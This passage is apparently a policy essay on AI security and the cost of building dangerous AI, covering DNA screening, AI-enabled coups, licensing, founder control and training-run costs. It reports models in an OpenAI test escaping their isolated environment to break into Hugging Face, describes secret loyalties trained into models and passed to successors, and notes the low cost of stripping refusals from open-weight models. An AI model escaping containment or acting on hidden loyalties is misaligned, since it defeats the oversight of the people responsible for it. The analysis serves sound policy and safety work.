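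Chan's proposals also concern how models are used. The United States and China could agree on what their companies' models should refuse to do, so that attackers could not turn to the more permissive country's models. They could exchange information about people who have tried to misuse models, and set up an emergency line in case a group attacked one country and made the attack look like another country's work. Shared rules like these could make commercial services safer, but they would not affect downloaded models.

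The essays are a good guide to what a sect or criminal group would do, but they are less useful for predicting what a very rich builder would do. A very rich builder might want a system nobody sells, such as one more capable than any other or free of all outside supervision.

### What resilience means in practice

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus from a computer design has to turn the design into physical DNA, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening those orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), everyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences must now use certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it. Those suppliers have to check both the customer and the sequence,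 which helps whether the design came from an AI system, a textbook or a stolen file.

The policy leaves a gap for a rich private builder, who needs no federal grant and could look for an uncertified supplier. In January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would have the Commerce Department write security rules for DNA synthesis. In June, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, which GEN covered in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology warns that AI could design harmful sequences that current screening tools do not recognise, so even universal screening would have a weakness.

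Kapoor and Narayanan propose that hospitals, schools, power companies and small government offices get the kind of security testing that technology companies already have. Experts would use AI to attack an organisation's systems with its permission, then report the flaws so that it could repair them. The precedent is encouraging, because programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been available for anyone to download for years, and they have become standard tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than outsiders do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied the same idea in April 2026 by giving selected organisations early access to a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. About two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan call such projects important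 but insufficient.

**Finance.** Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index during most of the trading day stops the market for 15 minutes. The pause gives people time to discover a cause such as a fabricated video of a central banker or a faulty trading program before automated selling spreads the damage. Exchanges don't have to identify an attacker, or even know that there is one. Banks also need backups that an intruder can't reach, and practice in restoring them, because a pause in trading can't repair corrupted records.

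All of these measures accept that some attacks will succeed. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *You Can't Export Control the Future*, expects AI security to resemble fraud prevention more than nuclear nonproliferation. Banks tolerate fraud because each loss is small enough to absorb. That reasoning does not apply to an engineered pandemic, where the first failure could kill millions.

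### When the lead is too short

A lead is useful only if defenders can act within it. Suppose criminals get a capability six months after its discovery and need three weeks to mount an attack, while hospitals need three years from the discovery to replace vulnerable software. The hospitals would be exposed for almost two and a half years, however good the new software was. These figures are invented, but the history of DNA screening shows how slow a defence can be. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how researchers demonstrated the danger in 2002 by making poliovirus from chemicals. Companies had voluntary screening software by the mid-2000s, and American practice then developed reactively. The national policy of November 2026 came 24 years after the demonstration and still doesn't cover every buyer.

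Kapoor and Narayanan's own view of technology strengthens this objection. They argue that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt it, but they admit that attackers don't have to wait for any organisation. Defenders usually do have to wait. A hospital must find the money, test the new system and train its staff, so the delays that protect workers from sudden change also leave patients' records exposed. Some organisations, however, are adopting AI too quickly to secure it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that this is happening among American operators of critical infrastructure, which gives attackers more to aim at.

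Even a long lead may not help if attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues observe that an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker model designed. A defender with better AI still has to test a treatment, manufacture it and get it to patients, while the attacker needs only one poison that works.

### A system that nobody can control

Resilience is weakest against a system that has escaped human control. Circuit breakers and backups work because an attack does limited damage and then stops, so people have time to recover. They might not have that time if a system copied itself elsewhere and adapted to each countermeasure. Toner says her argument does not cover this danger. She writes that people have long experience of criminals with new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves.

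Pilz and colleagues explain why the critical period would be less useful here. If the most advanced models are hard to control, defenders cannot safely rely on them. Careful companies might also slow down to make their systems safe and so lose some of their lead over careless ones. And if every leading company recognised that a certain kind of model was uncontrollable and declined to deploy it, the cost of building one would keep falling until somebody less careful could afford it. For such cases, they suggest that governments may need ways to halt particular kinds of research, a position close to that of people who support worldwide controls.

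Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence, as usually described, is a coherent idea. They recommend promoting competition and open-weight models, which spreads power among more people, but they concede that if they are wrong about superintelligence, this might make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They advise governments to pursue this policy cautiously and be ready to change course. Their other recommendations, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, don't carry this risk.

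This view is stronger when the threat is a small group trying to seize power through AI. If only a few licensed companies have powerful models, the public depends on those companies and on the officials who supervise them. Wider access gives others the means to check what the companies have built and to resist them.

### The defenders' reply

Rapid progress in algorithms gives defenders less time, but people who favour resilience point out that it also makes limits on chips fail sooner. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat a policy of scarcity, and that the damage would be worse in a country that had prepared no other defence. Hospitals can also start repairs before a particular model appears, since most of the flaws already exist.

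This reply makes a persuasive case for starting early, but it does not show that governments will. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves explain why the United States has underinvested in resilience. It requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a handful of companies almost alone. Resilience therefore depends on political will, as worldwide controls do, but one city or hospital can make progress without a treaty.

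On loss of control, Toner treats the two kinds of target separately. She thinks several controls on the largest computing sites look promising, including hardware features that could help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI. She has also found that people who call for nonproliferation often turn out, when pressed, to want only a delay of a year or two, and to be at least as worried about AI takeover as about terrorists.

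Toner's distinction implies that chip controls could still delay a billionaire who wants to train a system more capable than any other. If a sect wants help with a known pathogen, however, the public's protection depends on DNA suppliers, hospitals and vaccine stocks.

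## The view that the wealthy actors who matter already run AI companies

A billionaire who wants to train a system more capable than any other can work openly. Anyone may found an AI company, and chip makers, banks and other investors will compete to help. Some people therefore think it is a mistake to focus on hypothetical hidden projects. Wealthy people already fund frontier AI lawfully and under their own names, and a government that searched remote islands for secret data centres would miss the people with the most chips, staff and customers.

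Established AI companies can also lose control of their models. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that models in an internal test had found a flaw in their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. 余 (2026) reported in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that one was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released.

### Four privately funded ventures

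DeepSeek is the closest example of a single fortune building a leading model. The Chinese investor Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and paid for it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. According to *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, High-Flyer reportedly manages more than 70 billion yuan and earns about 5 billion yuan (some $740 million) a year. High-Flyer had also stockpiled the chips that DeepSeek used for its early research. In early 2025, less than two years after its founding, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the best closed models at reasoning. R1's widely quoted training cost of about $294,000 covers only the final stage of training, because DeepSeek started from a base model it had already trained at much greater expense.

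The hedge fund's money was eventually not enough. 虎嗅 puts the cost of a single training run for V4, a later model, at over $500 million, about two-thirds of High-Flyer's yearly profit. DeepSeek also had to move its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and competitors were hiring away its researchers. Liang had once said DeepSeek was short of advanced chips, not money, but in June 2026 he accepted outside investors in a round of more than $7 billion. The largest were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, as Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. A further round of nearly $16 billion followed. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

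Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in 2023, says it needed only 122 days in 2024 to turn a disused factory in Memphis into Colossus, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, these chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

Colossus has since grown, but Musk's fortune, one of the world's largest, was not enough by itself to fund that growth. Electrek (2026) found that xAI bought $506 million of goods and services in 2025 from Tesla, another company Musk runs, mainly batteries for its data centres. Tesla also invested $2 billion in xAI. In February 2026, SpaceX, the rocket company Musk also controls, absorbed xAI. Tunguz, an investor who analysed SpaceX's accounts, calculated that $12.7 billion of its capital spending went to AI infrastructure, and that Microsoft spent over six times as much. In June, SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares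 to the public, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*.

It is hard to tell what Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has done with its money. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two colleagues in June 2024 and raised $1 billion within three months. By July 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to figures in 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). It had no revenue, and 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, roughly one for every $200 million raised. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that SSI published no research in two years, and that its website during that time offered little except a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs.

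Nvidia then bought a large stake in SSI, reportedly for $5 billion. SSI had mostly used Google's chips until then. It now expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). In late August, Globes still reported only that a first product might be coming soon (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

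SSI is nearly as secretive about its research as the hypothetical project would be, but its leaders, investors and chip suppliers are publicly known. Nvidia examined the confidential research before investing, which shows that a supplier can gain access to a developer's work when the developer badly needs what it sells. Nvidia was judging whether the research was promising, though, not whether it was safe.

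Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion within five months. Its first product, released that October, was a service for retraining other developers' open-weight models. In one account, Nvidia has tied both Thinking Machines and SSI to itself with money and computing power.

These ventures suggest that a rich founder can get a large data centre within months, but a competitive model takes longer and depends on people who already know how to make one. They also make success look easier than it is, because journalists write less about rich people whose AI projects failed. All four needed a major chip supplier, and both of the ventures that began with a founder's fortune soon took other people's money. This dependence makes a wholly private project less plausible. It also gave investors and suppliers a chance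 to refuse, but they competed to take part instead.

### Taking power without needing people

Most of these founders say they want to build systems at least as capable as people. Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). That goal doesn't imply bad intentions, but whoever achieves it would control something no company has had before. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined what a leader could do with it in their 2025 study of AI-enabled coups.

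Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that nobody has ever seized a country alone. A coup needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the offices running and engineers to keep the power on, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader would no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that a single person might be enough to carry it out.

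They describe three ways it could come about. In one, a head of government or a military commander openly replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Each replacement might look sensible, since an army that automates more slowly than its rivals risks losing a war. But if the leader then gave an illegal order, nobody would be left in the chain of command to object.

The head of an AI company could act less visibly by training secret loyalties into systems that other people then buy. Davidson and colleagues add that such a loyalty could last, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and a disloyal model could pass its allegiance on to the next one. The original conspirators might need to tamper with only one generation. By the time armies and ministries used the systems, almost no one would know about the loyalty, so few people could leak it.

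A small group could also keep the best systems for itself. Company leaders see a new model before anyone outside does, and some officials may see it soon afterwards. If the model was far better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, they could use it to gain influence step by step, perhaps without breaking a law until late in the process. They would need a long lead over everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the public gets comparable models within a few months, which suggests that no group has such a lead now. A company that used AI to speed up its own research might gain one.

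The study's safeguards differ in who would have to adopt them, which matters a great deal if the person under suspicion runs the company.

| Way to power | Safeguards | Who has to adopt them |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing staff with AI that obeys one leader | Military and government AI must refuse illegal orders, and no one official may control all of it | Governments, with legislatures and courts to enforce the rules |
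| Training secret loyalties into AI | Audits of models and their training; security that stops senior staff from tampering | The AI company, unless a law or a customer requires them |
| Training secret loyalties into AI | Buying critical systems from several independent suppliers | Government buyers |
| Keeping the best AI for a small group | Sharing access with several groups; telling outsiders what new models can do; company rules against misuse that bind its leaders too | The AI company, unless a law requires them |

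Buying from several suppliers doesn't require any founder's agreement, which is a great advantage. It would fail if the suppliers had all trained their models on the outputs of one disloyal system, or if one company was so far ahead that no other was worth buying from. Audits are harder to rely on, because an auditor has to look for a behaviour that may appear only in response to a signal the auditor doesn't know, and needs training records that the company holds.

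DeepSeek's recent history suggests that leaders still depend on their staff. According to 虎嗅, its founder, Liang, needed outside money partly because DeepSeek had no mature share-option scheme to help keep researchers whom rivals were offering tens of millions of yuan. The argument concerns what happens as that dependence shrinks, and it would be too late to build the safeguards afterwards.

A leader who tried to seize power through AI would also risk losing control of it, because the leader would have to trust the AI completely and few people would be left to notice if it began acting for itself. But progress in making AI obedient makes this kind of coup more practical, because the power an obedient system gains goes to whoever gave the order. Training AI to refuse some orders, even from its owner, would help against coups, but the owner usually decides how to train it.

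### What a licence could do to the balance

Strict licensing is a natural response to the hypothetical billionaire building dangerous AI on an island. The government would let a few approved companies train powerful models and forbid everyone else from doing so. Critics worry that licensing would give those companies the exclusive access to powerful models that makes a coup possible.

If licensed companies could use 100 times as much compute as anyone else, everyone else would need about four years to match what a licensed company has today. This assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The gap would be wider if the licensed companies kept their methods secret, as they might have to for security reasons. MIRI's draft largely avoids this gap because its cap applies to every developer, although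 its technical body could grant exceptions.

A licence could also weaken the people inside a company who might object. Today, a researcher who resigns in protest can join or start a competitor, and an investor who loses confidence can back one. If only two companies were licensed, the researcher would have just one other place to work in the field and could not found a third company. The government would also have fewer independent experts to check a company's assurances, since nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge would work for a licence holder.

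In a simple model of the unilateralist's curse, 100 actors who each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe create an overall risk of 63%. Licensing only ten of them cuts that to just under 10%, provided the ten stay as safe as before. If having so much power raised each one's chance to about 9.5%, the overall risk would return to 63% and licensing would not have reduced it. Nobody knows how much concentrating power raises each actor's risk, but a tenfold increase seems unlikely if supervision is good and much more likely if it is poor.

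Licensing can improve supervision, because a few companies are easier to inspect than a hundred. A government can also attach conditions to a licence, such as outside audits, protection for employees who report wrongdoing, and a rule that no one may change a model's training alone. The critics' objection is strongest against a licence granted only on the basis of a company's size and competence, because the richest companies would qualify most easily.

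### How much a founder has to fear

Defenders of the existing companies reply that a founder running a well-known business, unlike a recluse, has directors, investors, employees, customers, regulators and reporters watching the company. A hidden project would have only a few employees who had agreed to keep quiet. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument. OpenAI acknowledged what its models had done, and 余 reports that within about two weeks Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX and others had formed an alliance to share security tools, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join. If the same thing had happened at a secret site, the victim might never have learned who attacked it.

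The board of directors is the check that founders can most easily disarm. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the company described one class of shares with one vote each and another with ten. If a founder owns a fraction s of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founder's part of the vote is:

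10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s)

This passes one half when s is just over 9%. Under these assumptions, a founder would need about 36% of the company to hold 85% of the votes, the share that Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* attributes to Musk. SpaceX's arrangement gives Musk more control than the formula suggests, because the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the directors on their own. He keeps that power as long as he holds most of the votes in that class, however small the class becomes. SpaceX is also a "controlled company" and told investors that it would use the resulting exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules.

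Liang's position at DeepSeek is at least as secure. DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* reports that he put 20 billion yuan into the June round, about 40% of the total, and held 84.29% of the economic interest afterward. Outside investors got no votes or board seats and may not sell for five years, so they also lack the threat to sell, which is normally the leverage left to an investor without a vote. The column credits Liang with all the votes, but this can't be quite right, since it also exempts the state's AI investment fund from the restrictions. If the fund does have a say, the only outside investor able to restrain Liang is a government fund. That may reassure someone who fears a rogue founder, but it doesn't address the risk of a founder and a government acting together.

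One reasonable argument for founder control is that a founder who cannot be outvoted can resist investors who want to release a system early for quick profits. Sutskever set up SSI to work without short-term commercial pressure. Futurum Group presents SpaceX's share structure as a deliberate choice for projects that take a generation, but concedes that it makes the company depend heavily on one person. The same control also lets a reckless founder overrule careful shareholders, and outsiders can only hope that a founder is careful and stays that way.

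A founder's voting control weakens public disclosure less than it weakens the board's oversight. SpaceX had to disclose publicly what xAI bought from Tesla and how much of its spending went to AI. Regulators also keep their legal powers however the company divides its votes. But these disclosures concern money. A reader can learn from a prospectus that a founder controls the board without learning anything about whether a model has a hidden loyalty. SSI, which has never sold shares to the public, discloses much less.

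Employees may be the most powerful check on an AI company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The staff used their power to restore a leader, so employees can't be relied on to always restrain one, but neither the board nor Altman could have run the company without them. A founder whose AI systems did the research would have much less to fear from a mass resignation. If that founder also chose the directors, customers might be the first people able to refuse to cooperate.

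## How much money a dangerous AI would cost

DeepSeek and xAI both eventually needed more money than their founders had put in, but they were paying for much more than a model. A company at the frontier has to experiment constantly, serve its customers and release something better every few months. A builder who wants only one dangerous system can skip some of that. Anyone training a model from scratch must at least pay for the training run itself, and that cost can be estimated from four numbers.

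### The price of a single run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, convert the size of a run into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

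Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 30% utilisation and $2 an hour:

- one chip performs about 1.07 × 10^18 operations an hour;
- the run takes about 94 million chip-hours, or 39,000 chips for 100 days (29,000 would be enough at 40%);
- the bill is about $190 million.

Denain and Wu use ranges instead of single values. For pretraining, they assume 15% to 35% utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The same run then costs:

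| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 187 million | $280 million | $370 million | $560 million |
| 20% | 140 million | $210 million | $280 million | $420 million |
| 30% | 94 million | $140 million | $190 million | $280 million |
| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $240 million |

A team that has never run tens of thousands of chips together would probably be near the top of the table. Reinforcement learning also costs more per operation than pretraining, because the model generates its own attempts at each problem, which chips do less efficiently. Denain and Wu estimate utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5% to 20%. If half the operations in the run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the cost would rise from $190 million to $370 million.

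Developers' disclosures suggest that the formula is roughly right. DeepSeek said that training V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, cost $5.6 million. The formula gives the same figure at 30% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 FLOP model, in a note that Willison (2025) reposted. At the same rates, $40 million pays for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

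These are prices for rented chips, but a builder with a remote site has to buy its chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the training run cost only $40 million. The lower figure covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, so it is the right one for a company that will use the same chips for its next model. A builder who wants only one model and cannot openly resell the chips would pay something closer to $800 million.

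At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 39,000 of them cost $1.2 billion. The site also needs buildings, cooling and power equipment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. The 39,000 chips would draw about 55 megawatts, so a data centre for them would cost $2.1 billion at the same rate per megawatt. This estimate is probably a little high, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity.

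Spreading the run over three years would make it much cheaper. It would then need only about 3,600 chips, and a site for them costs between $110 million and $190 million by the same two estimation methods. But the model's design would be three years old by the time the run finished, which matters a great deal when AI methods are improving quickly.

Electricity is a minor cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that energy made up 2% to 6% of the cost of developing four well-known models, while staff pay, including equity, made up 29% to 49%.

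### The research before the run

Developers also pay for experiments, machine-generated training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu could estimate these costs because two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They compared that spending, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI, with the likely cost of training the models each company had released. The last column of this table applies each company's ratio to a final run costing $190 million.

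| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied total for a $190 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $2.0 billion |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $1.5 billion |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $0.8 billion |

These totals are probably too high for somebody who wants a single model, since the companies were also paying for research that would help later ones. Cottier and colleagues counted only the work towards one model, including failed attempts, and assumed that it took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. That would put the total between about $220 million and $750 million.

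An imitator might pay even less. The leading company has to test many ideas to find the few that work at full scale, and its competitors can learn which ones work from publications and rumours. They can also study how a finished model behaves or train on its output. Even just knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to focus their effort. If this saves much money, companies behind the frontier would probably use a larger share of their compute for final runs, as MiniMax did. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

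Z.ai, however, is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on the estimated training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Denain and Wu conclude that estimates for three companies, with such wide margins of error, cannot show whether imitators save on research.

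The two Chinese companies' bills are informative even without a ratio. Each company rented most or all of its research compute and released several models in about a year, for $141 million in one case and $216 million in the other. Their models were not the best, but the bills are real examples of what a builder might pay if it were content to follow the leaders at some distance.

### What Anthropic's disclosure changed

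In 2024, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A training run of that size would cost $1.9 billion at $2 per GPU-hour and 30% utilisation.

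Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these had advanced the frontier, so the final training run of a leading model can cost under $200 million. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

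This worried people who want to limit compute, because the frontier AI laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and could miss many of the most capable models. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would cover runs costing $19 million or more. Sacks objected that a threshold this low would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories.

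International agreements would be harder to enforce if a frontier model took less compute than expected. backslashN pointed to Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their improvements in training methods. Plan A treats this as safe because inspectors would be watching every computing site large enough to exploit the improvements. If the compute requirement were lower than Plan A assumes, smaller sites that nobody watches would become dangerous sooner. Another user concluded that secret projects are easier than Plan A allows for, and that a pause in development could not last as long.

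The disclosure leaves out much of what a builder would have to pay for, and it may not cover Anthropic's strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suggested that one of these, Claude Fable 5, may have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or about $560 million at the same prices. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model to need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would cost $2.8 billion. Both figures are guesses. The disclosure also does not cover a stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally, which scored 186.3 in November on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, against 179.4 for the best Claude model on sale.

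The $190 million figure for a training run also leaves out research. Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, machine-generated data and reinforcement learning consume so much of it, as 机器之心 explains. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. Much of the $10 billion goes on serving customers, but a $190 million run would be only 2% of the total. An outsider with $190 million could afford the computation but would still lack the methods that made 10^26 FLOP enough.

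Some supporters of limits had already moved away from measuring single runs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies report how they use all their compute and that an independent auditor check the reports. They would also cap the share used to make models more capable, which is 64% in their example company. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year. The proposal addresses most of the spending, but it relies on companies filing reports, which a hidden builder would not do.

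### How fast the price falls

A given capability gets cheaper every year because training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. When b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). Ho and colleagues measured k in three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

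If chip prices stayed constant, a capability that costs $190 million today would fall in price as follows. The threefold rate is the older estimate that MIRI's draft agreement relies on.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $62 million | $21 million | $7 million | $770,000 |
| Sixfold | $31 million | $5 million | $870,000 | $24,000 |

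In an earlier forecast that also allowed for cheaper chips, the Washington think tank CNAS projected that the cost would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. That would reduce $190 million to $190,000, which is between the figures in the two rows.

The last column is too uncertain to rely on. Ho and colleagues got very different estimates from the three Llama families, and their full range runs from no yearly improvement to a 50-fold one. They attribute most of the uncertainty to k. They do not know why the newest family, Llama 3.1, implies much faster progress than the other two. They also left out models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, because the count would not include the compute used for the stronger model.

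If better methods cut the compute needed by anywhere near sixfold a year, the three-year run on 3,600 chips makes little sense. A builder who waited two years and then used the best available methods would need about a thirty-sixth of the compute, and could finish on the same chips in about a month. A long run is worthwhile mainly for a builder who expects to lose access to new methods.

The leading companies keep their best methods secret, so an outsider may well be cut off from them. Even published methods do not always explain a developer's results. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in a forum debate about algorithmic progress, compares three older families of models on a test of common sense. Gopher, which DeepMind described in 2021, reached the same scores as two families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter found almost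 nothing in DeepMind's paper that obviously explained the difference. If an outsider today were ten times less efficient than Anthropic, the $190 million run would cost $1.9 billion. At the sixfold rate, the outsider would have to wait about 15 months for the price to fall back to $190 million.

Ho and colleagues also assumed that the rate was the same for runs of every size, since they had too little data to test this. Davidson explains that the measured rate can be too high because some improvements help mainly in large runs. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next, and calculates that its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, an apparent gain of a little over threefold. But if the company tried its new methods at the old size, it might find that the old ones needed only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match them, a gain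 of 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the distortion is small when a company measures progress every few months. It could be larger for a builder whose runs are a hundred times smaller than the leaders' and stay that size.

The price also falls only for a fixed level of capability, so a builder who wants the most capable system in the world doesn't save money by waiting.

### Cheaper routes

Most dangerous uses of AI do not require the most capable system in the world, or a new one. The same formula, at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, gives these prices for smaller amounts of computation:

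| Amount of computation | FLOP | Price |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 10^20 | $190 |
| Largest run that MIRI's draft would allow without approval | 10^22 | $19,000 |
| Further training of an older model, at the limit in MIRI's draft | 10^23 | $190,000 |
| Largest version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | $2 million |
| Threshold that Anthropic proposes for frontier developers | 10^25 | $19 million |

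**Altering an open-weight model.** Stopping a downloaded model from refusing requests takes less than 10^22 FLOP, which costs well under $19,000. Making the model more capable costs more, but still far less than training one from scratch. The $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on R1 paid only for the final stage of training, and anyone who downloads a base model gets the expensive first stage for free.

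Figures in 机器之心's report show how much the later stages of training can add. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scores 142.5. o3's loss is only slightly lower, and it scores 149. GPT-4.5 predicts text distinctly better than o3 but scores only 137. OpenAI did not say how much the extra training cost, and its staff knew how to design it. But for a builder with some skill and a few million dollars, improving somebody else's model is a much better bargain than pretraining a new one.

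**Small models.** Criminals can often use a small model without modifying it. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six demanding tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Even the best of these models averaged only 52%.

Puri then broke real campaigns of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images into the text, sound and pictures each required, and measured the computing power needed to generate them. Ten V100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017, would provide more computing power than the highest estimate for any of the campaigns. The ten chips cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand.

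Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) can carry out such campaigns, and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved this. The campaigns are also far less harmful than mass killing. Still, Puri found that ordinary work, such as transcribing customers' calls or predicting protein structures, needs more computing power than any of the campaigns. Lowering a compute threshold would therefore stop this legitimate work before it stopped the campaigns.

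**Biology models.** The computation needed to train a model of AlphaFold's size now costs less than a good office chair. Larger biology models still cost little compared with frontier models. EvolutionaryScale reported training the largest version of ESM3 with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of the amount in Kaplan's disclosure. President Biden recognised this difference in his 2023 executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for models in general and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

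Creating a biology model costs more than the computation alone. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and DeepMind employed a large team to design it. The data and many of the methods are now public, so a second builder would not have to pay for them. Such a model cannot do physical harm by itself, so its owner would also need a laboratory, materials and people who know how to use them, which could easily cost more than training the model.

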